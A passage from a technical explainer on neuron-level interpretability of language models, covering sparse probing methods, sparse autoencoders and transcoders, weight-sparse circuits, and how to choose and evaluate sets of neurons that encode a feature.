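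Changing a single neuron could also be enough to change the answer. Arora and colleagues scaled the negative activation of L23.N8079, the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. For most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" in the Dallas example. This narrow intervention changed one number per token and disrupted one step of the reasoning. But all 50 questions concern capitals, so the experiment doesn't show how the same change would affect other text, or what else makes the neuron fire.

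The hand selection limits what the circuit explains. The six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. They also removed 12 neurons by hand, including L23.N306 and L16.N1241, because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. An attribution score measures how much a neuron contributes to an answer, so a neuron that contributes to almost every answer can also score high.

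### When the neurons don't match the label

Looking at individual neurons can reveal that the researcher's label was slightly wrong. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP and some manual selection to reduce subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. A dense probe for this task would treat singular and plural as two values of one feature. The ten subject neurons instead detect plurals, with singular as the default. They fire strongly on plural nouns, but their activations on singular nouns are about the same as on words that aren't nouns.

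The small circuit accounts for most of the effect. In the intact model, the log-probability of the correct verb exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.48 on average. Fixing the whole circuit at its average activations reduced this gap by 78%, to 0.76. Yao and colleagues chose the circuit by judgement and don't regard it as the complete mechanism, because another attention head carries some of the signal.

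In an arithmetic example, Arora and colleagues had Llama add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated sums by their last digit. They found at least one good match for each digit. L21.N10677, for instance, contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 1, with an AUROC of 0.999. They also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers from 2 to 9, and found only one for odd and even sums and one for divisibility by 5. A probe for "the sum is 47" could have succeeded without revealing that some neurons handle the last digit separately.

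Automatic descriptions would not have revealed this. L28.N10436 contributes mainly when a sum ends in 7, but its description is about years in texts about US presidents and history. The neuron may respond to numbers ending in 7 wherever they occur, or it may have several unrelated functions, and the circuit alone isn't enough to tell which. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description that mainly mentions Houston, so the label "Dallas" comes partly from the question the researchers asked.

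### When a direction is the better unit

A feature may lie along a direction that gives weight to hundreds of neurons. Ranking neurons would then produce many weak candidates, most of which also fire for other things, and any short list would leave out part of the feature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find such directions without labels. An SAE is a separate network with a hidden layer much wider than the vector it reads, commonly 16 to 64 times as wide. For an activation vector x it computes

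z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

and its standard training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_j|

The first term pushes the reconstruction to match x, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. A function f such as ReLU allows entries to be exactly zero. Each entry of z is one SAE unit, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. If the method works, a unit fires for one feature even when the underlying neurons are polysemantic.

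In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give some of the best-known evidence that these units differ from neurons. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and compared a random subset of units from an SAE with about a million units to every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the units, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Randomly chosen SAE units also scored as more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons, which typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Random neurons are the right comparison for describing a whole model, but someone searching for a French neuron needs only one good neuron, and the average is weak evidence about whether it exists.

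SAE units also have problems, because the copy x̂ is imperfect and the model may depend on what the SAE failed to reproduce. Arora and colleagues therefore include this reconstruction error as an extra unit in their SAE circuits, although it has no interpretation.

Feature splitting is another problem. A larger SAE may have separate units for French verbs, French nouns and French place names where a smaller one had a single unit for French, so none of them is "the" French unit. In feature absorption, a unit for a broad feature does not fire on some examples because a more specific unit fires instead. Suppose the vector for "bonjour" is the sum of a "French" direction and a "greeting" direction, which are orthogonal and of length 1. Representing it with two units, each with an activation of 1, adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. One unit that points halfway between them reproduces the same vector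 with an activation of 1.41, which adds only 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined unit, and the French unit may not fire on an obviously French word. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an account of both problems that treats concepts as sets of data points.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether the units that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn correspond to anything in the model. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. On real activations, SAEs with some components held at or near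 random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. So the fact that a unit looks interpretable is weak evidence that the model uses its direction.

Learned units can also misrepresent the steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLPs across several layers. In a toy model whose true computation was known, the transcoder could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The same failure on the Dallas question would hide the intermediate step, Texas, and show a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

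### Comparing neurons with learned units

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in detail with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take the input of one MLP and predict its output through a wide, sparse hidden layer. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and counted positive and negative activations separately.

| Test | Neurons | Transcoder units |
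|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model's predictions close to the original | Better, after training a linear correction | Worse |
| Reproducing the MLP's output | Worse | Better |
| Clear meaning at the strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Clear meaning over the whole range of activations | Worse | Better |
| Two-word phrases for which the chosen unit's top example contains the phrase | Close to 0% | 75.6% |

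With the correction in the first row, the neurons preserved the model's behaviour better than transcoders did, even though they copied its MLP outputs less accurately. This suggests that some of what transcoders reproduce makes little difference to the model's predictions. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures.

Searching for neurons with a classifier can turn up a neuron that separates the test examples well but responds mainly to something else, as the result for two-word phrases shows. Classifiers built on a few neurons detected the phrases almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text on which the chosen neuron fired most strongly, it almost never contained the phrase.

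Many of the units that transcoders learned had almost the same input and output directions as a single neuron, so in many cases it made little difference whether neurons or learned units were used. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such units made up 8.9% of a transcoder with 262,000 units but 63.8% of its activations. They were also the units most likely to reappear in a second transcoder trained from a different random start. In one pair of transcoders with about 65,000 units each, only 13,000 units reappeared, and 9,600 of those matched a neuron.

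The low correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet don't necessarily contradict this result, because the two studies measured different things. Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of many layers, and correlated activations over a wide range of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied single MLPs and compared weights. In the layer they examined most closely, the matching transcoder units fired only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so a unit and a neuron with similar weights could still have only modestly correlated activations.

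Units that match neurons were rare in the early layers of most of these models and common from about halfway through, so a neuron-level search is more promising in the second half of a model. L3.N669 fits this pattern, since layer 3 is the fourth of the six layers in Pythia 70M. All the transcoders in the main comparison came from dense base models, and the text was mostly English.

Some features involve a few neurons, rather than a single neuron or a direction spread across many. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, none of them specific to red. Transcoder units that combine two to four neurons isolate the "red" feature, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) starts from groups like these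 instead of single neurons or SAE units. Its groups matched SAEs on interpretability benchmarks and were better at steering a model's output. The paper also suggests that feature splitting may reflect how the model works, since the model may build specific features by adding neurons to a group that represents a broader one.

### Training a model to have simpler neurons

One response to polysemantic neurons is to train a model with nearly all its weights set to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily mix many features. The restriction also makes individual coordinates of the residual stream more meaningful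 than usual, since rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues trained a mask that decided which units to keep, fixed all the others at their average activations, and looked for the smallest set that still performed well. Over 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. For closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, they could follow every step:

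1. One neuron in the first MLP fires on any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron in that MLP is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Some of the units in this circuit were monosemantic on the whole training distribution, but others were not. In a circuit for nested lists, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, which suggested that a long list would weaken the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar capability made the same kind of mistake.

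Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. Changing a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's prediction as expected. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect.

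*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, February 2026) largely reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the pruning method could produce circuits that the model doesn't use. In the most striking test, a nonsense task, the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

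Drori also found units that changed their role after pruning. One separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another test, the prompts contained two names of opposite gender, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first name. A circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method. But many of the pruned circuits scored close to zero on those prompts.

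These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as Drori acknowledges. Most of the experiments also fixed the removed units at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though Gao and colleagues describe average-value ablation as an imperfect test of faithfulness.

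A commenter on Drori's post suspected, but had not checked, that recent work on neuron circuits has the same weakness. A search that ablates thousands of units at once has many chances to find removals whose errors happen to cancel out. The method of Arora and colleagues is less prone to this because it ranks neurons by attribution score instead of searching for the combination that performs best. Drori expects circuits built from attribution scores to be more faithful for a similar reason. Trying to find a neuron circuit for a nonsense task would test the commenter's suspicion directly.

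### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to do with the answer.

| Purpose | Unit to use |
|---|---|
| Find out whether the feature is readable, and at what depth | Layer |
| Detect or steer the feature, whatever the mechanism | Direction |
| Discover features nobody has named yet | SAE or transcoder units |
| Explain how the model reaches an answer | Set of neurons, with the attention heads that connect them |
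| Describe or edit one identifiable part of the model | Single neuron, if it performs nearly as well as the larger units |

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for the choice in the third row. An SAE is less useful when a researcher already has a label such as "is French text", because the label can guide the search directly.

The right unit can also depend on the location within the model. Attention heads and the residual stream have no neurons in the sense used here, so a direction is the natural unit there. In one circuit, Yao and colleagues traced agreement through individual neurons in the MLPs, but inside the attention head, a single direction in a 256-dimensional space carried essentially the whole effect.

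For a labelled feature in an MLP, a researcher can choose the unit by comparing how well probes perform with different numbers of neurons. They can train a dense probe on the whole layer, then measure how much performance drops when a probe uses only the best ten neurons, the best three, or the best one. If one neuron does almost as well as the whole layer, it is worth studying by itself. If three are clearly better than one, the set is the right unit. If performance keeps improving as hundreds of neurons are added, naming any one of them would be misleading, and a direction across the layer's neurons is the better answer.

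## Selecting neurons with a sparse probe

To find the k neurons in a layer that best predict a feature, a researcher collects labelled text, chooses k neurons, fits a linear classifier to those neurons alone and tests it on held-out text. Gurnee and colleagues developed this procedure, called k-sparse probing, for transformer language models, and most later studies follow it. Choosing the neurons is the mathematically hard step, but several quite different selection methods did about equally well in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. The dataset may therefore affect which neurons are selected more than the method does.

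### Choosing the negative examples

A probe only has to separate the positive examples in its dataset from the negative ones, so it can succeed by using a property other than the feature the researcher had in mind.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a feature they call is_politician. If the positives are names of politicians and the negatives are names of other people, a neuron that fires on all political content, including "The Democratic Party", would separate them as well as a neuron specific to politicians, because the only political text in the dataset is the politicians' names. If the negatives are random tokens instead, a neuron that fires on any person's name would also do well, because very few random tokens are people's names. Finding a neuron specific to politicians requires negatives that include both names of other people and political text that doesn't name a politician.

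Their own dataset for occupations has the first of these weaknesses. It compares politicians with actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers, so it can rule out that a neuron responds to people in general, but not that it responds to politics. It does guard against some other shortcuts. No name appears more than three times, so a few famous people can't dominate the data, and the probe uses only the activations on surnames, because first names correlate with properties such as gender.

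Their design for two-word phrases is stricter. They chose 21 phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security", and left out phrases in which one word makes the other very likely. For each phrase XY they collected 10,000 sequences of 24 tokens and recorded the activations on the last token:

- 2,000 sequences ended in XY, such as "social security".
- 4,000 ended in X and another word, such as "social media".
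- 4,000 ended in another word and Y, such as "national security".

Both groups of negatives are necessary. Without the third group, a neuron that fires on every "security" would score perfectly, and without the second, so would a neuron that fires on whatever follows "social". Even with both groups, every negative contains one of the two words, so a neuron that fires on "social security" and also on "prime factors" would still score perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that separated a phrase from its negatives almost perfectly but fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases in a larger body of text.

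Probing for grammatical features requires another restriction on the negative examples. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for verb tense, they used only verbs as negatives. With ordinary tokens as negatives, the probe could have succeeded by detecting verbs regardless of tense.

For French, the negatives were texts in eight other European languages. All of the texts came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, so the probe couldn't use differences in subject matter to tell the languages apart. The researchers took a random stretch of each document, in case the opening revealed the speaker's country. Because every text was parliamentary, a neuron specific to formal French speeches would score as well as one for French in general.

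Datasets can also contain accidental differences between classes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probed for whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text. One unit of a sparse autoencoder separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe read only the last token, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Checking which text a selected unit fires on can therefore reveal flaws in the dataset as well as in the unit.

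### Features that span many tokens

"Is French text" is a property of a whole passage, but a neuron has a separate activation on every token. A researcher can sample single tokens from French and other passages. This works if the neuron fires on nearly every French token, but the neuron may fire only under conditions the researcher can't know in advance, such as on the last token of a name. It would then be inactive on most of the sampled tokens.

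The usual alternative, as with dense probes, is to take the average or maximum of each neuron's activation over the passage, which discards which tokens the neuron fired on. Suppose one neuron activates at 0.5 on every French token and 0 on all others. Another activates at 2 on French nouns and 0 on all other tokens, and a quarter of the French tokens are nouns. Both average 0.5 on French text and 0 on other text, so a probe can't use the averages to distinguish them, although the first responds to French in general and the second only to French nouns.

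Checking the selected neurons on individual tokens can reveal patterns that averaging obscures. Gurnee and colleagues recorded their French neuron's activations on every token, which would have shown if it responded only to nouns. Averaging therefore does little harm when used to search for neurons, as long as nobody treats the averaged score as the final result.

### Why choosing neurons is hard

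Once the dataset exists, the problem is to choose k of the d neurons in a layer. The number of possible sets is

C(d, k) = d! / (k!·(d − k)!)

If fitting and scoring one small probe takes a millisecond, trying every set of neurons in one layer of Pythia 6.9B for one feature takes the following time.

| Neurons in the set (k) | Possible sets | Time to try all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 16 seconds |
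| 2 | 134 million | 37 hours |
| 3 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 23 years |

The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Most methods therefore give each neuron a score and keep the k highest. A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. A researcher has eight training texts, four of them French, and three neurons:

- Neuron A has an activation of 3 on the first three French texts and 0 on the fourth.
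- Neuron B has an activation of 2 on the first three French texts and 0 on the fourth.
- Neuron C has an activation of 0 on the first three French texts and 3 on the fourth.

All three neurons have an activation of 0 on the other four texts. The best pair is A and C, which together cover all the French texts. B covers only French texts that A already covers.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on the positive examples and its average on the negatives:

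s_j = |mean of a_j over positives − mean of a_j over negatives|

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed it as a ranking that needs only averaging and sorting, with no probe. The absolute value matters for gated neurons, which can respond to a feature with a strongly negative activation.

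Ranking neurons by difference of means favours those with large activations. A neuron that averages 52 on French text and 50 elsewhere, with a wide spread around both, outranks one that always activates at 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between the two classes by the variation within them.

Mutual information instead measures how much a neuron's activation reduces the uncertainty about the label:

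I(a_j; y) = H(y) − H(y | a_j)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y before seeing the activation, and H(y | a_j) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. It can detect relationships that a difference of means would miss, for instance when a neuron has medium activations on French text and either high or low ones on everything else. A linear probe on that neuron alone couldn't make much use of this relationship, though. Estimating mutual information for continuous activations is also slow, because it involves comparing each example with its nearest neighbours.

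In the example, the three scores come out as follows.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| F-statistic | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

All of them rank C last, so for k = 2 they choose A and B. A probe on that pair must miss the fourth French text, because both neurons are 0 on it, as they are on the texts that aren't French. The scores are correct for each neuron by itself, but they don't measure what a neuron adds to the others.

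### Scoring neurons together

L1-regularised regression takes this into account by fitting one probe to all the neurons with a penalty on the size of the weights:

minimise Σ ℓ(y_i, w·a_i + b) + λ·Σ |w_j|

where i runs over the examples, ℓ is the classification loss, w and b are the probe's weights and offset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, and the researcher ranks the remaining neurons by |w_j|. In the example, B gets no weight, because A has the same effect with a weight only two-thirds as large. C gets one, unless λ is too high, because no other neuron fires on the fourth French text. The method therefore chooses A and C.

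An L1 penalty can also determine how many neurons the probe keeps. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on one score for each of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The probe had to separate trivia questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten from those it never got right. Only 9 neurons kept a nonzero weight, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.811. When neurons are strongly correlated, however, which of them L1 keeps can be arbitrary.

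L1 may also keep too many inputs. In tests on artificial data, *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) found that L1 went on selecting irrelevant inputs however many examples it was given. On real data about gene activity in two types of lung cancer, L1 selected 171 genes, while an exact search for the best small set selected 50 and predicted the cancer type almost as well.

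Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, removes neurons in stages:

1. Fit a probe to a large set of neurons, with a penalty that combines L1 with the squared size of the weights.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights, for instance the top half.
3. Fit a new probe to those neurons alone.
4. Repeat until the desired k remains.

Refitting matters because a neuron's weight depends on which others are in the probe. If two neurons both help detect French, each may have a modest weight, and removing one can raise the other's weight. The method also produces a probe at every size as it removes neurons, so it suits a study of how performance changes with k. Its disadvantage is that it never restores a neuron removed early, even if that neuron would have belonged to the best small set.

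### Proving that a set is the best one

Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set directly and can prove that it has found it. For a set S of at most k neurons, let c(S) be the lowest value that a probe using only those neurons can reach on

Σ ℓ(y_i, w·a_i + b) + ‖w‖² / (2γ)

where the second term penalises large weights and γ sets how weak that penalty is. The task is to find the S with the lowest c(S). The algorithm, from Bertsimas and colleagues, avoids trying every set by using the fact that c is convex, or bowl-shaped, if one allows a neuron to be partly included. A flat plane that touches a bowl at one point lies on or below the bowl everywhere else. After fitting a probe to one set, the algorithm can therefore calculate such a plane and obtain a lower limit on c for every other set, including all those it hasn't tried. It then works as follows:

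1. Start from a reasonable set, such as the one L1 chooses, and calculate its c and its plane.
2. Find the set whose lower limit, given all the planes so far, is smallest.
3. Fit a probe to that set and add its plane to the collection.
4. Stop when the smallest lower limit is as high as the best c found so far.

At that point no untried set can be better. For example, if the best set so far has a c of 12 and the planes show that every other set has a c of at least 12, the search can stop. The procedure always finishes in a finite number of steps, but that number can be very large. In one run that Bertsimas and colleagues plotted, the algorithm found the best set quickly and spent most of its time proving that it was the best. A search that runs out of time may therefore have already found the best set but not yet proved that it is the best.

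Gurnee and colleagues kept the search manageable by first cutting each layer to the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means, so the proof of optimality covers only sets drawn from those 50. There are 19,600 ways to choose three neurons from 50, compared with 7 × 10¹¹ for a whole layer of Pythia 6.9B. They also stopped each search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k, and often needed a strong penalty on the weights to speed it up. The proof applies only to the loss on the training examples, so the chosen set may not do best on new text.

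### Refitting and scoring

Whatever the selection method, the researcher next fits an ordinary logistic regression to the chosen neurons. For A and C in the example, it could use the formula

p(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2·a_A + 2·a_C − 3))

which gives 0.95 for each French training text and 0.05 for each of the others.

The score has to come from other texts. Suppose there are 100 of them, 20 in French. A probe on A and B labels 18 texts as French, and 15 of these really are. Its precision is 15/18 = 0.83 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, so

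F1 = 2 · 0.83 · 0.75 / (0.83 + 0.75) = 0.79

A probe on neurons A and C labels 22 texts as French, 19 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.86, recall is 0.95 and F1 is 0.90. Choosing the better second neuron raises F1 by 0.11.

F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare because F1 depends on the share of positive examples. A probe that labels everything as positive scores 0.67 if half of the examples are positive, but 0.33 if a fifth are. Balanced datasets therefore have a higher baseline than Gurnee and colleagues' phrase datasets, which were one-fifth positive.

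Choosing the layer on the same texts that provide the final score also inflates that score. Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes in every layer and reported the highest test score among them, which will be slightly too high because the best layer's lead is partly due to chance. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing types of probe by picking the best one on one set of held-back examples and reporting its score on another.

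### Which method to use

Gurnee and colleagues compared all the methods except adaptive thresholding across their models and features. The table gives the F1 score in the best layer, averaged over all combinations of model and feature.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
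| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, the difference of means does as well as any other method and takes a third of a second. L1 does slightly worse, perhaps because the neuron with the largest weight in a probe with many neurons isn't always the one that does best alone. At k = 8, the two methods that consider neurons together do slightly better than the others, as the example with A, B and C would suggest, because ranking neurons separately can select several that carry the same information. Correcting for the spread of the activations, as the F-statistic does, made almost no difference on average.

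The comparison favors the difference of means. To save time, the researchers gave every method only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means in each layer, or 50 for optimal sparse probing, so no other method could select a neuron outside that shortlist. If the random neurons came from the same shortlist, that would also help explain why eight of them reach 0.755.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the difference of means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for a sweep over many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when proving that the selection is optimal justifies the computing time. They also suggest using a fast score to find promising layers and neurons, then an exact search to check and improve the choice. To find a single neuron, one can skip the ranking and fit a probe to each neuron in the layer.

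Researchers have mostly used the fast method. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used the absolute difference of means to study 58 features in 12 models. They took up to 5,000 tokens per feature, half of them positive, refitted a logistic regression for k from 1 to 64 and held back a quarter of the tokens for scoring. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) follows the same procedure, and Kantamneni and colleagues used the same score to choose autoencoder units for 113 datasets. To explain a particular output, researchers can instead use attribution scores like those Arora and colleagues used, which need no probe.

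Herbst and colleagues compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A single neuron in an expert often predicted a feature almost perfectly, while single neurons in ordinary models did worse. The researchers conclude that neurons in experts are less polysemantic. That may well be true, but the probing method also favours experts. Each expert was probed only on the tokens sent to it, so the router had already partly separated the tokens, as the researchers acknowledge. The reported score was also the best among all experts in all layers, which gives mixture-of-experts models many more chances of a high score.

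### The scope of the founding study

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features fall into ten collections:

- the human language of a text, its programming language, and the dataset it came from
- parts of speech, grammatical relations, and word forms such as tense and number
- visible properties such as capital letters, two-word phrases, and elements of LaTeX documents
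- facts about people, such as occupation, gender and whether they are alive

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* turned every feature into a yes-or-no question and fitted probes to every layer of every model. To see how concentrated each feature was, it used adaptive thresholding to reduce k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1.

As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons, while results for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. For some of the simplest visible properties, the probe needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

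Sparse probes also failed on some features. The researchers had hoped to find a neuron for falsehood using a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and performance kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy in the best layer reached 90%. The researchers suspect that even this large probe detected something like surprise at an unexpected word rather than falsehood. Dense probes for prefixes and suffixes were also fairly accurate, but no small set of neurons did well. Someone who looked only at the top-ranked neuron could have missed these failures, because a ranking produces a top neuron even when no neuron detects the feature well.

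All seven models came from one family and were trained on the same data. Every feature was either a yes-or-no property or a category converted into yes-or-no properties. Gurnee and colleagues are not confident that their findings extend to continuous quantities, such as a person's age.

### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov showed that one method of choosing neurons can score higher than another because of its classifier, even when it hasn't chosen better neurons. Earlier studies had often used the same probe both to rank the neurons and to test the ranking, so a strong classifier could make up for a poor choice of neurons.

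They studied M-BERT, a multilingual model that fills in missing words, and repeated the tests on a second model, XLM-R. The task was to predict grammatical properties such as tense or gender from a word's vector. Their "neurons" were the 768 entries of that vector, which are part of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Their results are therefore weak evidence about where features lie, but this doesn't affect the point about method.

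They compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a Gaussian probe, which models the activations in each class as a bell curve, and added whichever neuron helped most at each step. The third used the difference between the classes' mean activations. They also reversed each ranking, added a random one, and gave all seven to both the linear and the Gaussian probe. The tests covered 156 usable combinations of nine languages, 13 grammatical properties and three layers.

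In almost half of these, the results were as expected: every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking. The other half showed one of two patterns that shouldn't occur if scores reflect the quality of the ranking:

- Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own ranking.
- The linear probe did better with random or reversed rankings than the Gaussian probe did with its own ranking.

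The classifiers' strengths and weaknesses explain both patterns. Control tasks showed that the Gaussian probe was better at memorising which label belonged to which word, which helps even when the neurons are uninformative. But it failed when the activations didn't follow a bell curve, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common label.

Antverg and Belinkov propose holding the classifier fixed while changing the ranking, which also changed the conclusion about which ranking is better. With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. Testing each probe only with its own ranking could not have shown this. Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism, that a model may not use the information a probe finds, applies however good the ranking is.

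Rankings are also hard to compare because nobody knows which neurons are the right ones. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) notes that the field has no standard metric or benchmark for this, and proposes scoring each method by how far its neurons agree with those that other methods choose. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, but methods can share the same weakness. In the example with three neurons, the difference of means, the F-statistic and mutual information would agree with each other and so score higher than the methods that found the better pair.

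Gurnee and colleagues say that optimal sparse probing answers Antverg and Belinkov's criticism, and it partly does. If a three-neuron probe scores badly after an approximate ranking, the feature might still be readable from three other neurons that the ranking missed. If the search finishes with a proof that its choice is optimal, no other three neurons on the shortlist would let this type of probe fit the training data better. But the proof doesn't cover neurons outside the shortlist, and it can't show whether another type of classifier would read the feature better from the same neurons.

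A simpler part of their procedure probably answers the criticism better. They refitted the same kind of logistic regression after every selection method, so differences between the methods in their table come from the neurons selected, not from the classifier. Small probes are also less prone to the problem, since a probe on one neuron has only a weight and an offset, too few parameters to memorise many words. At k = 1, fitting a separate probe to each of the 16,384 neurons in a layer shows which one has the lowest training loss, without relying on a shortlist or a ranking.

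## What a small set of neurons means

The way a probe's score changes as k increases is evidence about how a layer represents a feature. If the score is high at k = 1 and hardly improves afterwards, one neuron carries nearly all the information that the probe can use. A score that is low at k = 1 and high at k = 3 has at least three possible explanations. The neurons may represent the feature in superposition, along with many unrelated features. The feature may be a union of narrower features that each have a neuron. Or it may be a conjunction of independent features that each have a neuron.

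### Reading the curve

A probe's F1 score normally rises somewhat as k, the number of neurons it uses, increases, because it has more information. When Gurnee and colleagues compared methods of selecting neurons, the average score rose by 0.09 between k = 1 and k = 3 for randomly chosen neurons, and by 0.045 for optimal sparse probing. If the score for a feature rises from 0.6 to 0.95 over the same range, the increase needs another explanation.

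The point at which F1 stops rising can understate how many neurons the model uses. F1 depends only on which examples fall on the correct side of a threshold. Later layers have to read the feature despite noise, so a wider gap between positive and negative examples is useful even after the probe classifies everything correctly. Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the probe's logistic loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. For two-word phrases in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the loss followed a power law as k grew, then abruptly stopped falling. They tentatively suggest that this break indicates how many neurons the layer uses for a phrase.

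### Superposition: "social security"

In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found what they believe to be the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Three neurons in the same layer fire on "social security" and rarely fire on phrases that contain only one of the two words. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so no single neuron identifies the phrase. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

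Some invented activations show how this can work.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| social media | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| national security | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| prime factors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| living room | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

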